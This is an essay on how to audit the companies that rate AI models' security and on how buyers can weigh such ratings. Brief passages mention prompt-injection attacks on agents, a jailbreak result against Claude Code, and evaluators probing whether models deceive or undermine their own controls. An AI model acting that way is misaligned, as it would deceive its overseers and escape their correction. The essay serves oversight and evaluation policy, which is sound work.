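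Pressure to soften a score is harder to see. Testing before release depends on developers volunteering access, so testers "have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An operator might therefore accept a doubtful objection even if nobody pressed it to. FAR.AI showed developers its full report before publication so that they could correct factual errors. This is good practice, but readers can't tell what changed. FAR.AI and other operators could publish a short log of what each developer asked them to change, what they changed, and how each change affected the score. If nearly every accepted change raised a score, readers would know to ask who had looked for errors that had made scores too high.

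## Who could audit the raters?

An auditor checking a rater for errors in both directions would need access to its saved answers and must have no stake in the result. No one regularly does this for model ratings, so the best evidence on whether such audits would help comes from factory inspections in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports signs that auditors often skipped measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper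 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of payment from the factory.
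- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the audits under the old rules had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest of them, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

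Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. All of them held a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting. The risk of losing it had not kept them honest, probably because hardly anyone checked their readings.

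The researchers introduced the measures together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the measures depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a bribe from the factory on top of the flat fee. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency.

### Which measures would work for model ratings

Re-inspection would be the easiest method to copy. A checker could re-mark a random fifth of an operator's saved answers, without seeing the original marks, to find errors in judging. The checker could also send some of the prompts to the model again to find wrong settings or invented results. This would have to be done before the developer replaced that version of the model, but within ten days would usually be soon enough.

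A check of this size would rarely correct an individual grade, but it is better at finding unreliable operators. Suppose the operator wrongly excused three of the hospital's 200 answers from Model 1, enough to turn its B into an A. A checker who re-marked 40 of the 200 would have a 49% chance of finding at least one error and less than a 1% chance of finding all three. If the operator made three such errors on each of ten models, a checker who re-marked 40 answers per model would expect to find six of the thirty errors, and would miss them all in only about one in 800 such checks.

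Six errors in the developers' favour wouldn't prove that the operator was biased, because its judge might miss harm in everyone's answers. The checker should compare the errors for developers who buy the operator's services with those for developers who don't.

Pollution is also easier to check than harm. The colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the law set the limit. People who re-mark a jailbreak test can tell whether the operator applied its own definition of harm correctly, but not whether the definition was good.

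Random assignment would help only where developers can choose their rater. It wouldn't help with F5, which doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model. RiskRubric is different because it has three scanner companies, one of which also sells private assessments to developers. The Cloud Security Alliance could randomly pick the scanner for each model from those that cover that type of product, at almost no cost.

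A common pool would be harder to set up because someone has to pay into it, though developers, large buyers and insurers could all contribute. A flat fee would remove the incentive to please a paying developer, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but a company that sells filters would still profit from making models look weak. Paying for accuracy would address both biases if overly harsh ratings were penalised as much as overly lenient ones.

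### Six candidates

An auditor of raters needs independence, access to the prompts, answers and verdicts, the skill to assess them, and some power over an operator whose verdicts are wrong. No existing candidate has all four.

| Candidate | Independence | Access to a rater's records | Competence | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Partial, because it needs its operators | Good, as a condition of joining | Relies partly on the operators | Can expel an operator |
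| Rival operators | Poor | Whatever the rater publishes | High | Bad publicity |
| Academics | Usually good | Whatever the rater publishes or shares | High, but slow | Bad publicity |
| Accreditation bodies | Good, though applicants pay | Good | Strong on laboratory procedure, limited on jailbreaks | Can withdraw accreditation |
| Government institutes | Good commercially, weaker politically | No known right | High | None known |
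| Statutory board | Good if well designed | By law | Would take time to build | Fines and bans |

The Alliance, which owns the RiskRubric scheme, could start auditing soonest because the scheme's scanners must already keep their records for audit. But it depends on the scheme's operators and has no authority over raters outside the scheme, such as F5 and Cisco.

Rival raters have the expertise to audit each other and will do it for free. Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and runs its own safety leaderboard, has published a critique of the one Microsoft runs for models on its cloud platform. Enkrypt AI gains if buyers lose confidence in Microsoft's leaderboard. Its criticisms may still be right, and a company with something to gain may search harder for flaws than a neutral reviewer would. But a guardrail vendor has little reason to point out that a competitor scored a model too harshly,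 or to publicise a flaw that its own leaderboard shares. Readers should therefore check a rival's evidence, and shouldn't assume a rating is sound because no rival has criticised it.

Academics have found many of the known errors in automated judges, and their work can change a rater's behaviour. Arena changed several practices after Singh and colleagues studied its leaderboard, although it kept private testing. But universities reward new findings, and few researchers could build a career on re-marking the same company's answers every quarter. Much of their work also concerns old models, such as Llama 2.

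### What accreditation would add

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Accreditation under it doesn't show that a certifier can tell whether an attack on an AI model succeeded.

ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, so it is much closer to what a model rater does. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, that its methods are valid for their intended use and that it acts impartially. It must also evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements and have a process for complaints. Many model ratings lack published margins of error or a clear way to contest a result, so a rater would have to improve on common practice to meet the standard.

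No model rater is known to have ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for its security ratings. Buyers can check a rater's claim to be accredited, because accreditation bodies publish a list of the tests that each laboratory's accreditation covers. A company accredited to test network equipment might mention this on a page about AI models, although it would be little evidence that the company's model ratings are reliable.

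Accreditation has the same weakness as Gujarat's certificates. An assessor who visits occasionally can confirm that a laboratory has good procedures, but the laboratory might not follow them between visits. The most useful part of ISO/IEC 17025 for raters may therefore be its requirement that laboratories compare their results with other laboratories' where possible. Typically, an organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories and sees which ones get the wrong result. For model raters, the samples could be test models with deliberate flaws and saved answers that people have labelled carefully.

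Attack methods change every month, which makes accreditation harder than for a blood test. An accreditation body could therefore accredit the procedure for adding and validating attacks instead of a fixed list of prompts.

### Government institutes and a statutory board

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ people who can attack models, and neither sells a filter. On 3 December 2026, a British minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). These tests depend on developers agreeing to them, and three months earlier Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal didn't end the relationship, since AISI later tested a different Anthropic model before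 release.

Neither institute has a known right to see a rater's records. They could still help by testing some of the models that commercial raters have scored and publishing their own results for the same versions. A rater that ranked the models very differently would then have to explain why.

Governments have interests too. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. In 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding may well be right, since DeepSeek's models have also done badly in independent tests. But a foreign buyer might reasonably want confirmation from someone outside the US government.

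A statutory board would have the most power. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private nonprofit that decides who can audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. Its inspectors also examine some of each firm's completed audits, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the readings.

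Even this board had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. Former employees of the board joined the accounting firm KPMG and helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. A board that inspected model raters would need to choose its samples at the last minute and restrict inspectors from leaving to work directly for raters.

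Such a board would also need a law to establish it, and legislators are unlikely to pass one just to supervise free leaderboards. They might if governments or insurers began to require a minimum grade, because a wrong grade could then lose a developer a contract or leave a hospital without insurance.

### Proposals for auditing AI

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. It recommends mandatory independent audits against clear standards, with key findings open to peer review. It also recommends that auditors involve the people most likely to be harmed, and that the auditors themselves be evaluated and possibly accredited. When a security company rates a model for hospital use, patients and nurses could suggest tests the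 company might never think of, such as whether the model reveals an appointment to a patient's abusive partner.

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, focus on auditors who have no contract with the company they examine and often get no cooperation from it. They compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. Their proposals include an oversight board to vet outside auditors and help them get access, and a national incident reporting system to direct auditors to where harm is occurring.

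Researchers could publicly test model ratings against incident reports, as bond ratings are tested against defaults. With a good national register of incidents, they could see whether models with an A had fewer incidents than models with a C, after accounting for how many people used each model and for what. Voluntary reporting wouldn't be enough, because companies that look carefully for break-ins would report more of them.

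*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the most detailed system, with four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1, which matches the best current practice, would be the starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 would give auditors more non-public information, so they would rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

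The paper also recommends an accreditation programme and a board, similar to the one for financial auditors, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Audit findings would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, a rule that model ratings need too. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well, but their employers could gain from the demand that mandatory audits would create.

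These proposals are mainly about auditing AI companies or their systems. Applying them to raters would require less access, because an auditor could learn most of what it needed from the rater's own files. For example, it could check whether a judge had marked 200 answers correctly without seeing a model's weights or a developer's internal messages.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. Senate Bill 315 passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit. The law applies this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law that requires third-party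 audits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law's requirements for auditors. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier-model safety experts. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require it to read them on site and restrict its notes. The audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and any significant failure to comply.

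These rules are stricter than any that apply to a public leaderboard, but the main problem from Gujarat remains because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still want next year's contract. Latham & Watkins' account of the law includes no random assignment of auditors, no payment from a common pool and no one who repeats a sample of the auditor's work.

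Officials may not see all of the evidence either. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general might obtain the unredacted report in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

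Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI have not had the decades that financial auditors have had to agree on these, so the first few audits may do much to set the standard for later ones.

The auditor checks compliance with the Act, not general resistance to jailbreaks. The law also doesn't cover organisations that rate models without the developer's request. No known AI law requires such raters to be licensed or inspected.

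General law offers some protection against inaccurate ratings. In 2023 a US appeals court revived a false-advertising claim by Enigma Software against a competitor, Malwarebytes, which had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat". The court treated these labels as testable statements of fact. A model developer might try the same argument against a rater that competes with it. But lawsuits are expensive. Developers will sue only over scores that are too low, and a buyer misled by an overly high score might never find out.

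The European Union already regulates unsolicited raters in another field, sustainability. Under rules that began to apply in July 2026, providers of sustainability ratings need authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, must disclose their methods and must keep rating separate from consulting. Similar rules for AI would affect many of the security companies that publish leaderboards.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

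Auditors need access to confidential material, and the people who provide it usually want some control over what the auditors publish. Anthropic had this kind of control over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed an internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

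In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and used that right extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

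METR published much less of its evidence from the later assessment, even though Anthropic had no veto, than from the earlier review, where it published everything under a veto. This is probably because the earlier reviewers saw only a single report, while the later team saw far more information that a competitor could use. A contract without a veto is still better because the company can't bury a bad result, but readers of the later assessment have to take more on trust.

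METR's terms allowed it to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had also controlled what METR said about the redactions.

Some British MPs wanted the full assessment, and Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for it. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing information could speed up other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential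 copy by 11 December.

Byrne's request is reasonable, because showing the evidence to a few people in confidence is much less likely to help competitors than publishing it. Anthropic could fairly worry that a parliamentary committee might leak it. As a compromise, officials with the right expertise could read the evidence on site, as METR did, and tell the committee whether it supports the conclusions.

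OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they don't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

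One of these projects comes close to an audit of a rater because it will check the tests and not just the models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Someone could do the same at Gray Swan, whose private test items outsiders can't inspect.

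That audit should need fewer redactions than METR's. Buyers mostly want to know how often a rater's verdicts were right, for which models, and in which direction it erred, and an auditor can publish those numbers without revealing any prompts. The contract should also let the auditor report any redactions and bar the rater from blocking publication, because a rater with a bad result would have an incentive to block it.

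### Who checks the checker?

Auditing a rater can be worthwhile even though the auditor might also be careless or biased. No checker is beyond doubt, and requiring an auditor for every auditor would go on without end. In Gujarat, nobody re-inspected the engineering colleges' work, and false reports still fell by 80%. The colleges didn't depend on the factories for this work and had little to gain from a false reading.

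Further layers also get cheaper quickly. If each one re-examines a fifth of the work below it, a test with 200 answers needs 40 second opinions, then 8 third opinions, then one or two more. Even an endless series adds up to only a quarter of the original number:

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

Human reviewers cost more per answer than an automated judge, so the bill would rise by more than a quarter. But most of the extra cost would come from the first layer.

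More layers won't help if every layer makes the same mistake. A different kind of check would be better, such as a test model with a planted flaw. A scanner that misses the flaw has failed, regardless of any reviewer's opinion. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

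Raters could also audit one another. Accreditation bodies already do this under an international arrangement, and raters could re-mark samples of answers that other raters have marked, with a neutral party choosing the samples. Raters might agree to be lenient with each other, but if several took part, any one of them could win customers by exposing the deal.

The regress is worse when the evidence stays secret. MPs can't tell whether METR interpreted Anthropic's data correctly, because they can't see the data, and a second private auditor would leave them in the same position. Raters can avoid this by publishing their retired test items and verdicts. Anyone could then check the auditor's work on those items, even if they had to wait a year.

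### Keeping room for small critics

Accreditation could make ratings more reliable but still do harm if it silenced people who can't afford it. A laboratory has to document its procedures, pay for assessments and keep paying to stay accredited. Large companies can absorb the cost, and some might welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. NSS Labs made a similar complaint about the testing protocol for antivirus software. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements in Illinois to limit the number of qualified auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

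If only accredited laboratories could publish security findings, buyers would have seen the commissioned test's 0.00% but not the 67% from Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code.

A demonstrated attack is easier to check than a leaderboard. The person who found it can publish the steps, or give them to the developer in confidence, so that others can try them. Readers of a ranking of 50 models have to accept thousands of verdicts they can't see. Accreditation therefore makes sense for rankings, particularly when a government or an insurer relies on them, but it should never be a condition for publishing an attack.

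An accreditation scheme could also accommodate small raters. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so a university team could qualify to test for prompt injection without also having to test for weapons knowledge. The EU's rules on sustainability ratings include a lighter temporary regime for small providers. If large raters paid fees in proportion to their revenue, the scheme could charge small ones little or nothing.

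Critics who work alone or in small teams also need legal protection, since a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research, provided auditors follow established best practices. If large evaluators define those practices, a researcher working alone might lose protection for failing to follow a procedure designed for a team of twenty. A short list of duties, such as not touching other people's data and giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw, would be safer.

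Buyers might still ignore anyone without a certificate. To prevent this, an accreditation body could require each accredited rater to respond when an outsider reports a working attack that its test missed. The rater would have to try the attack within, say, 30 days and publish whether it worked, even if it decided not to change the score.

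## How should buyers and developers weigh a rating from a single operator?

Until someone regularly audits the raters, a buyer, such as a hospital, has to decide for itself how much to trust an A from one of them. It can treat the A as evidence that the model is secure, but the more often the operator gives an A to models that don't deserve one, the weaker that evidence is.

### What an A is worth

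Suppose the hospital has a list of 100 models, half of which are secure enough for its task. An operator gives an A to 80% of the secure models and to 40% of the rest, so 40 secure models and 20 insecure ones get an A. If the hospital picks a model with an A, the chance that it is secure enough is 40/60, or 67%, up from 50%.

This is an example of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of an A if secure / chance of an A if insecure)

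The odds start at 1 to 1, and the A multiplies them by 80/40, making them 2 to 1, or 67%. If a second operator has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, another A doubles the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second operator reuses the first one's tests and judge, it was bound to give the same A, so the chance stays at 67%. For most pairs of operators, the chance will fall between 67% and 80%, as with scanners whose errors are correlated.

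A lower grade is evidence too. In this example, 20% of secure models and 60% of insecure ones miss an A, so missing it lowers the chance that a model is secure enough from 50% to 25%. These chances also depend on how many models are secure enough to begin with. If only ten of the 100 were, an A would raise the chance from 10% to 18%.

A harsh test is of little use if acceptable models fail it almost as often as unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares attack campaigns by how different their results are for safe and unsafe models. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, surviving it multiplies a model's odds of being acceptable by nine. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models instead, surviving it multiplies those odds by only 1.5, and failing it is almost no evidence that the model is unsafe. A buyer should therefore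 not worry much about a bad grade from a filter vendor that gives nearly every model a bad grade.

No operator appears to publish the two rates that the hospital needs. FAR.AI publishes its judge's error rates, but those describe single answers, not how often whole models get the wrong grade. To estimate how often insecure models get an A, an operator could test models with known weaknesses. Kaur, who works for the research arm of the security company APIsec, writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

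It is harder to estimate how often secure models get an A, because nobody can be sure that a model is secure. An operator could use models that skilled attackers have spent months failing to break, although some may have undiscovered weaknesses. Both rates also depend on the task, since a model can be secure enough to answer questions about parking but not to handle patient records. The alternative is to wait and see whether models with good grades cause less harm.

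### Do security scores predict harm?

Researchers have compared ratings of companies' cyber defences with later break-ins, and the ratings do predict them to some extent. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched BitSight's ratings of 12,000 organisations with insurance records from 2018 to 2021. It took each rating from the start of a year and counted the attacks the organisation reported during that year. Organisations rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely to report an attack as those rated 750 or more. BitSight supplied the ratings but never saw the insurance data.

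Organisations reported incidents in only 2.35% of almost 16,000 company-years. A bad rating was a reason for concern, but these figures imply that even in the lowest band, no more than about 11% of organisations reported an incident in a given year.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re studied 62,000 companies and more than 1,000 claims for *Scanning the Horizon* (2024). The worst-scoring fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best-scoring fifth, but claim rates differed little among the other four fifths. Gallagher Re built its own statistical model from BitSight's data, so the result doesn't show that BitSight's published rating works equally well. Gallagher Re also sells insurers tools for using such data.

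Some of this predictive power may come from size, because large companies attract more attacks. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, tested how much BitSight's scores improve breach predictions for 38,345 companies. In pairs where only one company had a breach, a prediction based only on sector and number of employees rated that company as the higher risk 76.5% of the time. Adding the scores raised this to 77.8%. Studies of model ratings would face the same problem, because popular models would also attract more attacks.

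*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) largely avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself in other years. Across 3,528 hospital-years, each extra point on BitSight's scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which would compound to about 45% lower odds for 100 points. BitSight provided the ratings but no funding, although Johnson had been an early adviser to the company and held stock options.

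The paper's estimates of breach risk are less reliable. Its summary puts the yearly risk for hospitals with low ratings at 14% to 33%, while its main text puts it at 38% to 49%. Neither range describes an ordinary hospital, because the researchers built the sample around 257 hospitals that had suffered a breach.

The largest effect comes from a rater's study of its own ratings. SecurityScorecard's *Applying AI Driven Methodologies to Generate More Meaningful Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024) reports that companies with an F are 13.8 times more likely to have a breach than those with an A. SecurityScorecard had tuned its weights to match breach data, so the figure would be more convincing if an outsider repeated the study on later breaches.

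A score can also predict breaches without testing defences directly. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) estimates breach risk from the technologies visible on a company's website. A company that changed its website to improve such a score might not become harder to attack.

No known study has compared model security ratings with real incidents. The closest is probably *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to check whether safety tests for AI agents predict results on other tests. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. This is encouraging, but the plausible range is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure willingness to help with harmful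 requests. A model that does well on both could still cause harm in some other way.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.64 with scores on a test of recognising safe behaviour, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### A buyer's procedure

Since nobody knows how well model ratings predict harm, a buyer should use them alongside other evidence. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

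1. Match the rating's harms and settings to the planned use. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but was second worst at resisting prompt injection. (Its good score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails also scores well.)
2. Read the part scores before the total. Marsh McLennan found that four components of BitSight's rating predicted incidents better than the overall rating did. Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) reports that raters' overall scores often give weight to data with little or no predictive value, and that some insurers have started using the components instead.
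3. Check the test date, the model version and the version of the rating method.
4. Ignore gaps within the margin of error.
5. Look for a second operator, and check whether it wrote its own attacks and used a different judge.
6. Run a small test on the real system, with its own instructions, filters and tools.
7. Decide how much the rating should count by estimating what a failure would cost.

Sambamoorthy and colleagues tell users of Cisco's leaderboard that they are responsible for their own assessment. Even a small one is worthwhile. If 60 different attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the success rate of similar attacks. The hospital should also run the same attacks on a system it knows is vulnerable, such as an old model with the filters off. If they fail there too, they were probably too weak to be a useful test.

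For the last step, Kaur gives a rule that compares the harm from using an insecure model with the harm from rejecting or delaying a secure one. If the first harm is 100 times as large as the second, the buyer should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is secure. If it is only twice as large, odds of 2 to 1 are enough.

The hospital might want both an internal chatbot to answer staff questions about leave and parking and an agent with access to customer records to handle billing queries. The same procedure would lead to very different checks for the two.

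| Step | Internal chatbot | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and settings | Offensive or misleading answers in ordinary chat | Prompt injection and data leaks, with tools connected |
| Part scores to read first | Reliability, refusal of harmless questions | Prompt injection, privacy |
| Date and version | Check when buying and at each major update | Recheck whenever the model, filters or tools change |
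| Gaps between models | Choose on price if the scores are close | Use the hospital's own test to separate close scores |
| Second operator | Useful if free | Needed, with its own attacks |
| Test on the real system | An afternoon of staff trying to mislead it | At least 60 different attacks, using invented records |
| Role of the rating | Can settle the choice | Can only narrow the shortlist |

In the invented example, a single A gives odds of 2 to 1, which is enough if accepting a bad chatbot would harm the hospital twice as much as rejecting a good one. If accepting a bad billing agent would do 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the hospital would need As from seven independent operators, because each A doubles the odds, so six give 64 to 1 and seven give 128 to 1. It is unlikely to find seven independent operators.

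A larger test can help up to a point, but telling low failure rates apart takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model produced no failures on 915 independent prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% would improve a hundredfold. The same improvement in the odds of 0.005% over 0.01% would take about 92,000 prompts without a failure.

When failures are rare but very costly, the hospital should therefore limit the damage instead of relying on more tests. It could let the agent open only one customer's account at a time and require staff to approve anything it sends. If this cut the cost ratio from 100 to 4, A ratings from two independent operators would be enough.

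### Minimum grades in procurement

Some buyers will want a simpler rule. ReversingLabs quotes John Carberry, marketing chief at the security company Xcape, who suggests refusing any model that scores below a B on security and privacy. He would require an A for an application that handles sensitive customer data and accept a B for a low-risk internal chatbot.

A minimum grade is easy to apply, and it stops a department from choosing an obviously weak model because it is cheap. It also gives developers a commercial reason to improve. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that failing FAR.AI's proposed minimum for public procurement is informative, because the minimum requires models to withstand only attacks that other developers already defend against.

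Evidence from company ratings gives some support for setting a low minimum rating, because Gallagher Re's model was good at finding the worst fifth of companies but poor at ranking the rest. If ratings of AI models work similarly, excluding the bottom fifth would be useful, but requiring an A would reject many models for little benefit. In the example with 100 models, accepting only A-rated models would let through 20 insecure models and exclude 10 secure ones. Requiring an A from two independent operators would let through only 8 insecure models but exclude 18 secure ones.

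Requiring a minimum grade can also make the grade less informative. Once a contract depends on an A, developers have a strong reason to train their models for that test. Maple and colleagues warn that this can raise scores without making the models more robust. If it raised the share of insecure models with an A from 40% to 70%, the chance that an A-rated model was secure enough would fall from 67% to 53%, only slightly higher than before the rating.

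Companies already try to raise their cyber ratings. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) proposes software to predict which fixes would improve a company's score and by how much. Such software could help a company fix real weaknesses. But the fix that adds the most points may not prevent the most attacks, because BitSight's overall rating was a worse predictor than some of its components.

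Requiring a minimum grade from one operator gives that operator great power over developers, who would have more reason to buy its services or put pressure on it. The requirement can also exclude a good model that nobody has rated, a risk that is greater for small developers. Model 1 would miss a minimum of A by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

Requiring zero failures would be worse for most purposes. By Kaur's figures, a test of 520 prompts with no failures favours a true failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. A test with one failure still favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, so a buyer who rejected a model for that one failure would be treating fairly good evidence as bad. However, a single confirmed failure is enough to reject a model if it is of a kind that must never happen, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon.

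If the hospital wants a minimum score anyway, it should set a low minimum for the part scores that matter to the task and specify the version of the rating method, so that a change in the weights doesn't change the rule. It should reject a model automatically only if the score falls below the minimum by more than the margin of error. Developers with borderline or unrated models should be able to submit other evidence, such as a test by another operator. A model that passes should still go through the rest of the procedure.

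### When a developer gets a low score

A developer should first try to reproduce the attacks that worked. One low score can call for several responses. Suppose Model 1's developer obtains the 24 answers that the judge marked as harmful. Fifteen came from one jailbreak technique, four were harmless, and five answered questions about dangerous drug doses, which the developer allows the model to answer because nurses need the information.

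The developer should fix the weakness behind the 15 answers, even if it thinks the overall score is unfair. Training the model to refuse those 15 prompts would raise the score, but a slightly different version of the attack might still work. To check the fix, the developer should keep some of the attacks out of training, then test the model on those and on techniques it hasn't seen. Kaur recommends publishing the gap between results on known and new kinds of attack.

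The developer has good reason to dispute the rating over the four harmless answers, as it would if the operator had tested the wrong version or used the wrong settings. For the five answers about drug doses, the developer should publish an explanation instead, because the operator applied its definition correctly and the developer disagrees with the definition. The hospital may agree with the developer, while a school may prefer a model that refuses such questions. The explanation should include the score and describe what the model does, so that buyers can decide which model suits them.

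The developer shouldn't delay the fix while it argues about the rest. It should also warn customers if the weakness could affect products they already use.

### How to cite a high score honestly

Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that developers routinely cite test results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. These reports often leave out basic information. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests behind a rate of harmful answers.

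Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2, an early model, to give a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore couldn't calculate the share of harmful responses, which would have told them more about what users would see than the share of prompts did.

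Anyone citing Model 2's rating honestly would state that the model resisted 190 of 200 jailbreak prompts, sent once each, with a margin of error of about three points. They would name the operator, the test date, the model version and any filters, and link to the full result. They would also give the privacy score of 84 and the reliability score of 82, which aren't visible in the overall A, and, if the test didn't cover prompt injection, say so.

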